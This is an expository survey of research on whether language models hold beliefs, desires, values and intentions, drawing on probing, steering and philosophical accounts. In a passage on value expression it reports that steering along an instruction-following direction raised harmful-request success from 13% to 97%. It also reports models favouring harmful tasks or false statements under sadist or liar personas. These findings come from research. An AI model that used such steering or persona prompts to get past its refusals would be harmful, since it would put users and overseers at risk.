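Coherence requires decoded beliefs to fit together logically, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 probes for true statements failed this condition. They were right over 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. An experimenter can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add to one.

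Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that separated true from false claims about the sizes of numbers, but not about the locations of cities, would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic condition. A model that tracked the truth with a different code for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation that researchers could use to find out what it believes about a new subject.

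Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model advises someone leaving the house in the rain to take an umbrella. If experimenters shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a case that fails this condition. Its models read sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and an ideal predictor would keep a running estimate of the current state. A probe could read that estimate accurately from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small model. Yet the researchers couldn't control the model's predictions by changing the estimate, even when they replaced all the activations at that point.

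Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. On uniformity, probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, but this is weaker evidence than if probes trained on one subject had worked on the others. The results were particularly good for single attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

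### Sixteen answers and one number

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried to do so in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, partly by offering models imaginary bets. Interpretationists ask whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict what it will do next, and Smolin and Wilder made that question precise enough to measure.

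Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were profiles of real patients, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second set came from games of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf, and the unknown was one player's role. The third set came from social science experiments, and the model had to predict whether the average outcome was higher in condition A or condition B.

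Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. In three of them, it estimated how likely the event was, once as a number between 0 and 1, once as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five probability ranges. In the other 13, it made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these 13 prompts included no rule for deciding. The other 12 included a probability threshold, a bet, or a statement of how bad each kind of error would be, which served as the rule.

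A threshold, a bet and a ratio of harms can all describe the same decision. Suppose a model puts the probability of kidney disease at 40%. If the prompt tells it to screen any patient whose probability is at least 33.3%, it should screen. If the prompt offers a bet that gains 2 points when the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, the average gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, so it should accept. If missing a sick patient does twice as much harm as screening a healthy one, the expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 without screening and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 with it, so it should screen. Under all three rules, the answer changes from no to yes at a probability p of one third, where 2p = 1 − p. A model that put the probability at 25% should answer no each time. Smolin and Wilder also used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which are equivalent to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

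They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief, and have to infer it because they can't observe it. The probability that the model states is scattered around z. For each decision j, the chance of a yes follows a logit model:

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

Here logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The slope βⱼ has to be positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. A larger slope makes the switch from no to yes more abrupt. The model's effective threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no, which occurs when logit(z) = −αⱼ / βⱼ. For example, if βⱼ = 4 and αⱼ = 2.77, the threshold is one third, and the chance of a yes is 76% at z = 0.4 and 16% at z = 0.25.

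Requiring the slope to be positive matters because, without restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, adds that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. A program that turned down every bet would be an example. For Wilder, a system has beliefs only if its behaviour can be predicted by treating it as at least roughly rational given what it believes.

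Smolin and Wilder tested the idea by fitting the formula on some cases and then applying it to new ones. In the new cases, they inferred z from a model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the judgements from the decisions in the same way. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. For capable models, the index was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and scores broadly followed the models' general capability.

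The predictions for the most capable models remained accurate in harder tests, where Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two kinds of rule, or on two domains, and predicted the third. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one made almost no difference. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of z inferred from all the other answers.

A model that states a probability of 40% and then turns down the two-to-one bet has broken the rule, but it may still have a degree of belief in Smolin and Wilder's sense. If it accepts such bets whenever z is above one half, then z predicts its choices well, and the model has only put the threshold in the wrong place. It could also be averse to risk. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for a bet than for an equivalent decision in another form, but this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest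 models. The improvement probably isn't due to size alone, since on a different multiple-choice test, *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that belief consistency improved with further training on code and mathematics but not with size by itself.

So for capable models, belief is a good category for predicting one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. But the result provides little evidence about mechanism, because Smolin and Wilder didn't examine activations and they prompted the models to write out their reasoning before answering. A model could therefore estimate the probability from scratch in each of the 16 runs, write it down and compare it with the rule. The answers would agree because the same patient profile leads to roughly the same estimate, even if no lasting internal state connected them.

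Another of their experiments indicates that the written reasoning does affect the estimates. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation among estimates for the same case depended on which reasoning the model had written. Some of what z measures is therefore specific to a particular conversation and not to the model in general. Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs.

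### How firmly a model holds an estimate

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose two people start with no opinion about a coin. One sees one head in two tosses, and the other sees 20 heads in 40. Both should put the chance of heads at 0.5. If the next toss is a head, the standard formula, (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), raises the first person's estimate to 0.6 and the second's only to 0.51.

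Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this firmness in nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They presented the same coin tosses either as a written-out record or as a total of heads and tails, then added new tosses and used the change in the model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. Sixty-four tosses should be worth 64 in either form, but depending on the model, they were worth 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a total. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the text, the same tosses were worth 58 to 67 in both forms.

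To explain this, Li and colleagues propose that the models hold an answer without the evidence for it, and work out how firm the answer is each time from the text they reread. If so, z could predict a model's choices about a fixed case but still predict poorly what the model will conclude after it gets new information. The proposal would also fit with how coherently models behaved in response to Smolin and Wilder's prompts, which always asked for written reasoning.

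### Believing a claim and accepting it

People often act on claims they don't believe. A defence lawyer may plan a case as if the client were innocent while doubting it in private. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for the purpose at hand. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. Acceptance is also voluntary in a way that belief isn't. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) gives the example of scientists who accept Newtonian mechanics as a useful approximation, although they know quantum mechanics has replaced it.

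Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that current probes can't show whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it. An accepted claim also affects a system's outputs, may appear in many domains, and has to be reasonably consistent with other claims the system accepts. So a representation could do well on use, uniformity and coherence without being a belief. The same problem applies to Mendozza and Søgaard's steering result, since pushing the activations along a truth direction might only change what the model accepts in that conversation.

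Friedman and Duede point to two differences between belief and acceptance that an experiment could use. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. Suppose a model reads a maintenance log that records a valve as closed. One prompt asks for a summary of the shift, and another, with the same log, asks whether a worker can safely open the pipe. If the model has a belief about the valve, its representation of "the valve is closed" should be equally strong in both cases. It may still advise against opening the pipe, because a 5% chance of error matters more when someone could get hurt. If the model only accepts the claim, the representation itself should be strong for the summary and weak for the safety decision.

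The experimenter would then keep the task fixed and change the evidence by adding a log entry that says someone reopened the valve. A belief that the valve is closed should weaken, but an acceptance that it is closed could survive, especially if the prompt had asked the model to assume this for planning.

Other studies bear on parts of this experiment. Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes and found that the effective thresholds of their strongest models were close to those the prompts implied. They measured those thresholds against probabilities the models had stated when the prompt mentioned no stakes. This suggests that making a missed diagnosis more serious changed the decision but not, or only slightly, the estimated probability of disease, as expected of a belief. A more direct test would mention the stakes first and then ask for the probability.

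The findings about evidence are less consistent. Li and colleagues told models that a source had reported a certain probability of heads, then showed them new tosses. When they asked for the model's estimate one way, no amount of evidence changed it. When they asked another way, the reported figure had as much weight as 54 tosses, although an ideal reasoner would treat the two questions alike. The same information therefore behaved like a fixed assumption under one question and like an ordinary belief under the other. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also found that models' confidence responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. It is still undecided whether the distinction between belief and acceptance applies to language models.

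Some researchers deliberately set the distinction aside. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition of deception by Ward and colleagues that replaces belief with acceptance, where an agent accepts a claim if it acts as though it were certain of it. Researchers can then test for deception without assuming anything about a model's mind. But the definition doesn't distinguish an agent that believes a claim from one that only acts as though it does.

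### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede conclude more broadly from the trouble with acceptance that researchers should first observe what models do across many settings, then use those observations to guide the search for mechanisms. For a language model, the setting is mainly the conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training, its standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much earlier text it has.

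They take the idea from a 2017 article about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone studying an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists. Their more detailed example is weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such wide signals were mostly used for communication and that prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

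Friedman and Duede cite *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) as an example of the approach with language models. The experimenters asked models for their views, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the issue, faced attempts to persuade them, or read and did research. Afterwards their stated views had shifted significantly, and their choices had also shifted. This is useful to know when deploying a model, whether or not the model has beliefs.

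The argument seems right about probes trained on plain statements in a single setting. But internal evidence might still separate belief from acceptance, because researchers could take a probe reading in every version of the valve experiment's prompt and compare it with the model's choice. Friedman and Duede allow for this, though they regard designing the data for such a probe as a research task in itself. Behaviour alone can also be ambiguous. A model that changes its stated view after a debate may have revised its estimate or may be going along with the other side, and Friedman and Duede concede that a stated belief need not be an actual one. Smolin and Wilder see studying behaviour and studying internals as complementary, because researchers can use a precise account of the behaviour to work out what kind of mechanism to look for.

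### Tracking what a character believes

Language models also represent the beliefs of other people, and researchers know much more about the mechanism here. Given a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, a capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, traced how models keep belief and reality apart. They studied models from three families, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and searched for a small set of directions along which copying activations from one text to another changes the answer in a chosen way.

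One set of directions holds the colour. Copying their contents from a text about a red cup makes a model answer "red" when it would have answered "blue". When Steele and colleagues found these directions using only questions about the character's belief, the same directions also controlled answers about the real cup, with 87 to 95% of their original effect. They call this set of directions a value slot, meaning that it stores a colour without marking it as the character's belief or as the truth.

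A different set of directions, at the last token of the question, selects which colour the model reads out. Steele and colleagues call it a router. When they copied it from a text about another object in another colour, that colour never came with it. In every case they tested, a router taken from a text about a belief made the model answer with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and one taken from a text about reality made it answer with the cup's true colour. The two routers are largely separate, since using either one in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random set of directions of the same size changed almost nothing.

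The study also shows how a probe can mislead. In one of the models, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. But the model made its selection at the end of the question, so a researcher with only the probe would have looked in the wrong place.

These results concern beliefs that a model attributes to a character, not the model's own beliefs. "Reality" in these texts is just what the text asserts, and the model has no independent information about Anna's cup. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Their texts were also mostly about colours and followed a few simple patterns, and representations of belief may be less reliable in freer text. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) found that representations of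 beliefs in 12 models had a clear structure but were sensitive to changes in the prompt.

A model can also judge sentences about belief much as people do without applying the same principles to speakers. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. This puzzle is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Like people, the models generally judged these sentences more sensible than contradictions and less sensible than ordinary sentences. They also found the sentences much less odd when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what they would say in various states of mind and, separately, what state of mind a speaker must be in to say each sentence.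 The models attributed the paradoxical sentence to speakers in states in which the models themselves would not have used it, and this mismatch became more frequent when they reasoned before answering. Their written reasoning mostly applied a remembered rule about the paradox, and some models mentioned Moore by name nearly every time.

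## Belief and desire: whether models keep what is true apart from what is good

A person can believe that a shop is open and can also want it to be open. The two attitudes have the same content, and philosophers traditionally distinguish them by direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, so when the two disagree, the belief is wrong. A desire that doesn't match the world isn't wrong, and it moves the person to change the world. In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the man comes home with margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the man can't fix his mistake by changing his own.

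We often can't tell beliefs from desires by behaviour alone. On Robert Stalnaker's account, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Each definition depends on the other, so the same action can fit several combinations of belief and desire. Someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.

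An experimenter can try to change either a language model's values or its beliefs by altering its activations, then check whether the other changes too. If the model keeps the two separate, pushing its activations towards "good" should change what it favours but not its factual judgments. People don't always keep them separate, as wishful thinking shows, but someone who comes to favour a four-day working week doesn't usually change their mind about unrelated facts, such as the order of the alphabet.

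### An axis drawn from opinions

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format, the model answered A to support each statement or B to oppose it. In the other, it rated its support from 0 to 9.

To find the axis, they took the activations at the last prompt token for 134 of the statements, chosen to roughly balance support and opposition. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions, or components, along which a set of points varies most. The directions from the two formats correlated most strongly at layer 28, at 0.761. At that layer, the first component explained 26.3% of the variation in the activations, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's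 choice. No other component had a correlation above 0.3 with that choice.

Steering along this axis also changed how positive or negative the model rated news headlines. When the prompt offered only two words, steering shifted the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana".

For the factual test, Lu and colleagues gave the model 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", asked whether each was right or wrong, and extracted an "objective truth" axis in the same way. They then scored the same statements on both axes, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.995. With simple sums such as "1 + 2 = 4", the correlation was 0.988.

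The two axes are different directions despite these figures, as the correlation between the directions themselves was only 0.640. Suppose a set of statements differs only in the first of two activation numbers. The differences between their scores on the axis (0.6, 0.8) are exactly 0.6 times the differences on the axis (1, 0), so the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 although the cosine between the axes is 0.6. Very simple statements, all with the same two possible answers, are likely to come close to this case. The axes therefore share a component that accounts for most of the variation among these statements.

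Steering had a large effect on factual answers. Lu and colleagues gave the model 30 questions about the alphabetical order of two words and 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered. Steering against the correct answer made errors more common in both tasks, and the reasoning often changed to suit the error. For example, a steered model would write that "i" comes before "h" to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house". Asked whether toads are frogs, the model listed the differences between them when steered towards "no" and cited their classification when steered towards "yes".

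Lu and colleagues use the term "coherent hallucination" for false reasoning that supports the answer. Within the usable steering range of −1 to 1, each unit of steering towards the truth divided the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 in the alphabet task and 19 in the factual task. On open-ended topics, such as whether aliens have visited Earth, the model's arguments also moved from opposition to support as the steering increased. At the two extremes, 67% and 37% of these arguments were still sound.

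The study then repeated the main tests in eight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In every one, steering changed value judgments and judgments of sentiment, and pressure against the correct answer produced more coherent hallucinations on the factual questions. Only four models were accurate enough to enter the alphabet reasoning task. The results for single letters varied more:

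| Model | Correlation of scores on the two axes | Correlation of the axes themselves | AUROC for the model's own answer | AUROC for the correct answer | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
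| Gemma 2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

### Truth or assent

Lu and colleagues conclude that models represent "good" and "true" on a shared dimension, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. Valence is how positive or negative something is, and assent is agreement with a claim. If this is right, these models merge two categories that humans distinguish.

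A less surprising explanation is that the axis could represent an approving or rejecting answer, whether the grounds are truth or value. In every task that bears on truth, the model has to answer "right" or "wrong", or "yes" or "no", and it has to support or oppose the value statements. Lu and colleagues also took the activations from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer.

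The results in the table mostly suggest that the axis tracks assent rather than truth. In seven of the eight models, it predicted the model's own answer better than the correct one. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got only 51% of the alphabet statements right, which is close to guessing, yet the axis predicted its answers perfectly and the correct answers much less well. The exception is the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, where the axis separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, although the model answered only 78% of them correctly. In that model, the axis can't simply represent the answer the model is about to give.

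An experimenter could test whether the axis represents truth or assent by reversing the question. If a statement is true, the correct answer to "Is this wrong?" is "no", so an axis for truth should still place the statement on the positive side, while an axis for assent should place it on the negative side. Another control would be a task that doesn't ask for a verdict. Steering along the axis should make a model finish "3 + 8 =" with the wrong number if the axis represents truth, but not if it only represents assent.

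Lu and colleagues report neither control. They predict that the axis would have little influence on a direct calculation like 3 + 8, because the calculation requires no stance. If that prediction is correct, the model's knowledge of arithmetic is separate from its values, and the two share only a mechanism for endorsing or rejecting a claim. The false steps in the steered reasoning are some evidence against this narrow interpretation, since "i comes before h" isn't itself a verdict. But the prompt already included a request for a verdict, so the model may have written whatever steps would lead to the verdict it was going to give.

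The word-pair test suggests that the direction involves more than assent, because a choice between "happy" and "sad" contains no claim to agree with. So approval of a claim and positive feeling probably share a direction in these models. It is unclear whether truth also shares it.

### Which task the model would rather do

A model can also show a preference without giving a verdict on anything. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and let it choose one and carry it out. Their 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices, they worked out a single utility score μ for each task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, gives the formula:

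P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if one task scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

Gilg and colleagues then trained a probe to predict a task's score from the model's activations while it read that task by itself. The probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of training. The probe could still be reading a descriptive representation, which records what a thing is like. The researchers wanted an evaluative one, which records how favourable the thing is to the model in the current context. For example, ice cream can be represented as cold or as good. If Gemma likes mathematics, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict many of its choices.

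An evaluative probe's score for a task should change when the model's preferences change, even if the task doesn't. Adding "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt shifted both the model's choices and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and across a set of such instructions the two shifts correlated at about 0.95. In a finer test, the prompt gave the model a ten-sentence biography, and one sentence was changed from saying it liked a subject to saying it disliked it. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task on that subject had the largest shift in probe score among 50 tasks.

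Gilg and colleagues could also steer Gemma's choices with the probe's direction. They added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Gemma's chance of choosing the favoured task went from about 1% at one extreme of steering to 99% at the other, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. But when the researchers deleted the direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99% of its choices stayed the same, so the model doesn't need the direction to choose. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe that predicted preferences even better gave almost no control over choices in a small pilot.

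The same probe bears on the question that Lu and colleagues left open. Gilg and colleagues gave each model 500 true and 500 false statements without asking it to judge whether they were true. The statements appeared either as something the user asked the model to say or as the model's own answer to a question. Although the probe was trained only on preferences between tasks, it scored the true statements higher on average, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. These differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores are normally distributed.

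When the prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the pattern reversed, and false statements scored higher by almost the same margin. The direction therefore seems to track what the current character would favour saying, so the earlier result may not show that the model merges true with good. A model could prefer true statements as an honest assistant and false ones as a liar while keeping belief and desire entirely separate. It needs some way of telling true statements from false ones to have either preference.

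Even this interpretation goes a little beyond the evidence. For comparison, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a separate model that only encodes text. It separated true statements from false ones about as well, and its scores also reversed when the prompt called for lies, so the wording of the conversation might explain the whole pattern. With harmful tasks, only the preference probe's scores reversed. In Gemma's replies, it rated harmful tasks below harmless ones by default and above them when the model played a sadist called Damien Kross.

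A direct test of direction of fit would be to steer Gemma along the preference direction while it answers plain factual questions. Gilg and colleagues measured the effect of steering on choices, refusals and the attitude of the model's replies, but not on factual accuracy.

### What a desire has to do

As with belief, whether such a preference counts as a desire depends on the theory. According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, many philosophers hold that a desire is an evaluative representation that drives behaviour, perhaps with further conditions. Gemma's preference direction comes close to meeting this definition, at least when used for steering.

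On Stalnaker's dispositional account, an agent that wants something tends to act in whatever ways it believes will bring it about, so single choices are not enough to establish a desire. *AI Wellbeing* finds a better example in Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on a language model with added files for memories and plans. The program gave one inhabitant the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That agent invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. An interpretationist would also attribute a desire here, since little else connects the day's conversations. But this desire is an English sentence in a file that the program feeds to the model, so the example doesn't show how a model represents desires internally.

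Thomas Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu add that desires direct attention, so someone who wants a party will notice a shop window full of balloons. The Smallville agents do consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. Gilg and colleagues didn't look for a similar effect in Gemma.

On the hedonic theory, to desire that something be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. If a model can't have conscious experiences, this theory implies that it can't have desires either. *AI Wellbeing* objects that an agent might act purely from a sense of duty, and have the desires that duty requires, without taking any pleasure in it.

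### Wanting without enjoying

Iwan Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) considers whether models themselves have anything like pleasure and displeasure. A state has functional valence if it plays the causal role of a pleasant or unpleasant state, whether or not anyone feels it. Functional valence differs from desire because someone can badly want a thing but enjoy it very little when they get it, as seems to happen in some addictions.

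Williams reviews three studies. In one, researchers at Anthropic studied representations of emotions. In another, Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations as if the models had taken part in them, and asked which conversation had made them happier. In the third, researchers trained a small model to navigate a text maze where some squares brought a reward and others a penalty, and extracted a direction for each.

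All three found internal states that come in positive and negative forms, vary in strength and respond predictably to events. Williams regards these conditions as thin, because a preference, a belief about what is valuable, or a belief about a character's feelings could meet them equally well. Thicker conditions come from research on people and animals. Pleasure should motivate a subject to get more of something, and displeasure should motivate it to get less, including by changing the experience itself, as someone does by taking a painkiller. Valence may provide a common scale for comparing unlike options, such as resting and looking for food. It is the subject's own, and it biases attention, memory and the interpretation of ambiguous events.

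The evidence on these is thin or missing. Ren and colleagues gave models a command that ended the conversation. Models used it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them unhappy, though the strength of the link varied a lot between models. But a model that had learned which topics are inappropriate might do the same. None of the three studies tested for the effects on attention and memory, or for an equivalent of the painkiller. Williams considers the steering results of Gilg and colleagues the strongest evidence so far on the common currency, but only a weak sign of valence, because a chess player can track the value of a position without feeling good or bad about it.

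The maze study also found that directions for value affect judgments of fact. The model answered factual questions and was then asked whether its answers were correct. Adding the direction for penalised squares lowered the probability of "True", and adding the direction for rewarded squares raised it. The first direction also made the model doubt itself repeatedly in mathematics problems. This resembles the result of Lu and colleagues and has the same weakness, because confidence was again measured by the model's verdict. Williams thinks the direction may represent how well the model is doing relative to its goals, which would affect both its mood-like language and its confidence in an answer.

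### Values of its own and values on instruction

"Value" may cover more than one mechanism. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses unprompted, which they call intrinsic, with those it expresses when prompted to hold them. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition and achievement, and collected answers to more than 26,000 real user queries with and without an instruction to prioritise one value.

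For each value and each condition, they found a direction from the difference in means between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't. The intrinsic direction v_i and the prompted direction v_p for the same value overlapped. To see what each had of its own, Han and colleagues removed the overlap, for example with

v_i − ((v_i · v_p) / (v_p · v_p)) v_p

which leaves the part of the intrinsic direction at right angles to the prompted one. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each version and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. Averaged over five languages, the whole intrinsic direction raised scores for the target value by 1.74 points and the whole prompted direction by 2.21. Without the overlap, the intrinsic direction raised them by only 0.47 and the prompted direction still by 1.62.

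The shared part seems to represent what the values mean. When Han and colleagues plotted it for all ten values, related values fell near one another, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. The intrinsic remainder made answers more varied. For achievement, some units linked to the intrinsic remainder responded to mentions of personal projects and setbacks even when nobody named the value, while units linked to the prompted remainder tended to respond to explicit keywords.

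Much of what the instruction adds is not specific to any one value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. They then gave models harmful requests with a prompt that encouraged compliance, and steered along the average difference. On one standard set of these requests, the success rate rose from 13% to 97% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 27% to 89% for Qwen. Steering along the same direction also made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation more closely.

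So the category partly splits. A model told to value tradition uses some of the same machinery as one that favours tradition unprompted, but it also relies on a general tendency to follow the prompt. This tendency resembles the defence lawyer's acceptance more than belief.

This raises a doubt about the preference direction in Gemma, because many of the tests changed the model's preferences by instruction. Gilg and colleagues considered whether the direction might only measure compliance with the prompt. They trained the probe without such instructions, and steering could still make the model choose a helpful task over a harmful one while it was playing the sadist, which counts against simple compliance with the role. They found less evidence of a mechanism common to every character. A probe trained on the default assistant predicted the preferences of several prompted characters, but it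 failed almost entirely on a version of Qwen that the researchers had retrained to be a sadist.

### From preference to intention

An intention goes beyond a desire because it settles what to do. A diner may want both the soup and the salad, but once the diner intends to order the soup, the choice is made unless something prompts a rethink. Williams, who has also written about intentions in language models, writes that many philosophers now take seriously the idea that existing models have states such as beliefs, desires and intentions.

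The experiments on Gemma may contain an example. Gilg and colleagues recorded the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn, just before the model begins to answer. They copied these into another run with the same two tasks in the opposite order. The copied activations reversed the model's choice of slot in 57% of cases. Copying one layer at a time worked mainly in layers 28 to 34, whereas steering the preference worked best in layers 17 to 26. The model seems to evaluate the tasks first and then store a decision, which later layers use to produce the answer.

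A stored decision that follows evaluation and controls action plays part of the role of an intention, but it is less clear what this one contains. In a smaller set of cases, copying normally reversed 84% of choices, and it still reversed about 31% after the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. In those cases, the stored state was probably closer to "take the second one" than to a plan to do a particular task. An intention should also survive distractions and guide the choice of further steps. The experiment ended when the model named a task, so it can't show whether this state does either.

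## Truth: whether logical, factual, fictional and moral truths share one representation

Philosophers have long separated truths of definition from truths of fact. "A triangle has three sides" is a truth of definition because we can check it from the meaning of "triangle" without inspecting any triangles, while "water boils at 100°C at sea level" is a truth of fact because it depends on how water behaves. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Philosophers usually group truths of logic, such as "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C", with truths of definition.

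Fictional and moral truths are harder to classify. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is the right answer in a quiz about *The Lord of the Rings*, but Frodo never existed. David Lewis treated the sentence as short for "In the story, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is literally true. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "Lying to a jury is wrong" can be true. Moral realists think it can state a fact, whereas A. J. Ayer thought it only expressed the speaker's disapproval.

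People use the word "true" for logical, factual, fictional and moral claims. A language model might represent each kind of truth separately, or it might have one representation for all of them. If it has one, a probe trained to distinguish true from false statements about geography should also work on statements about Tolkien's novels.

### From a lie detector to a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected models to keep track of truth because it helps them predict text. For example, a writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by adding that people used to believe this, whereas text that begins "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a probe (a small neural network) on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth.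 The probe was right 71% of the time on average for one model and 83% for another. Asking one of the models directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, worked little better than guessing.

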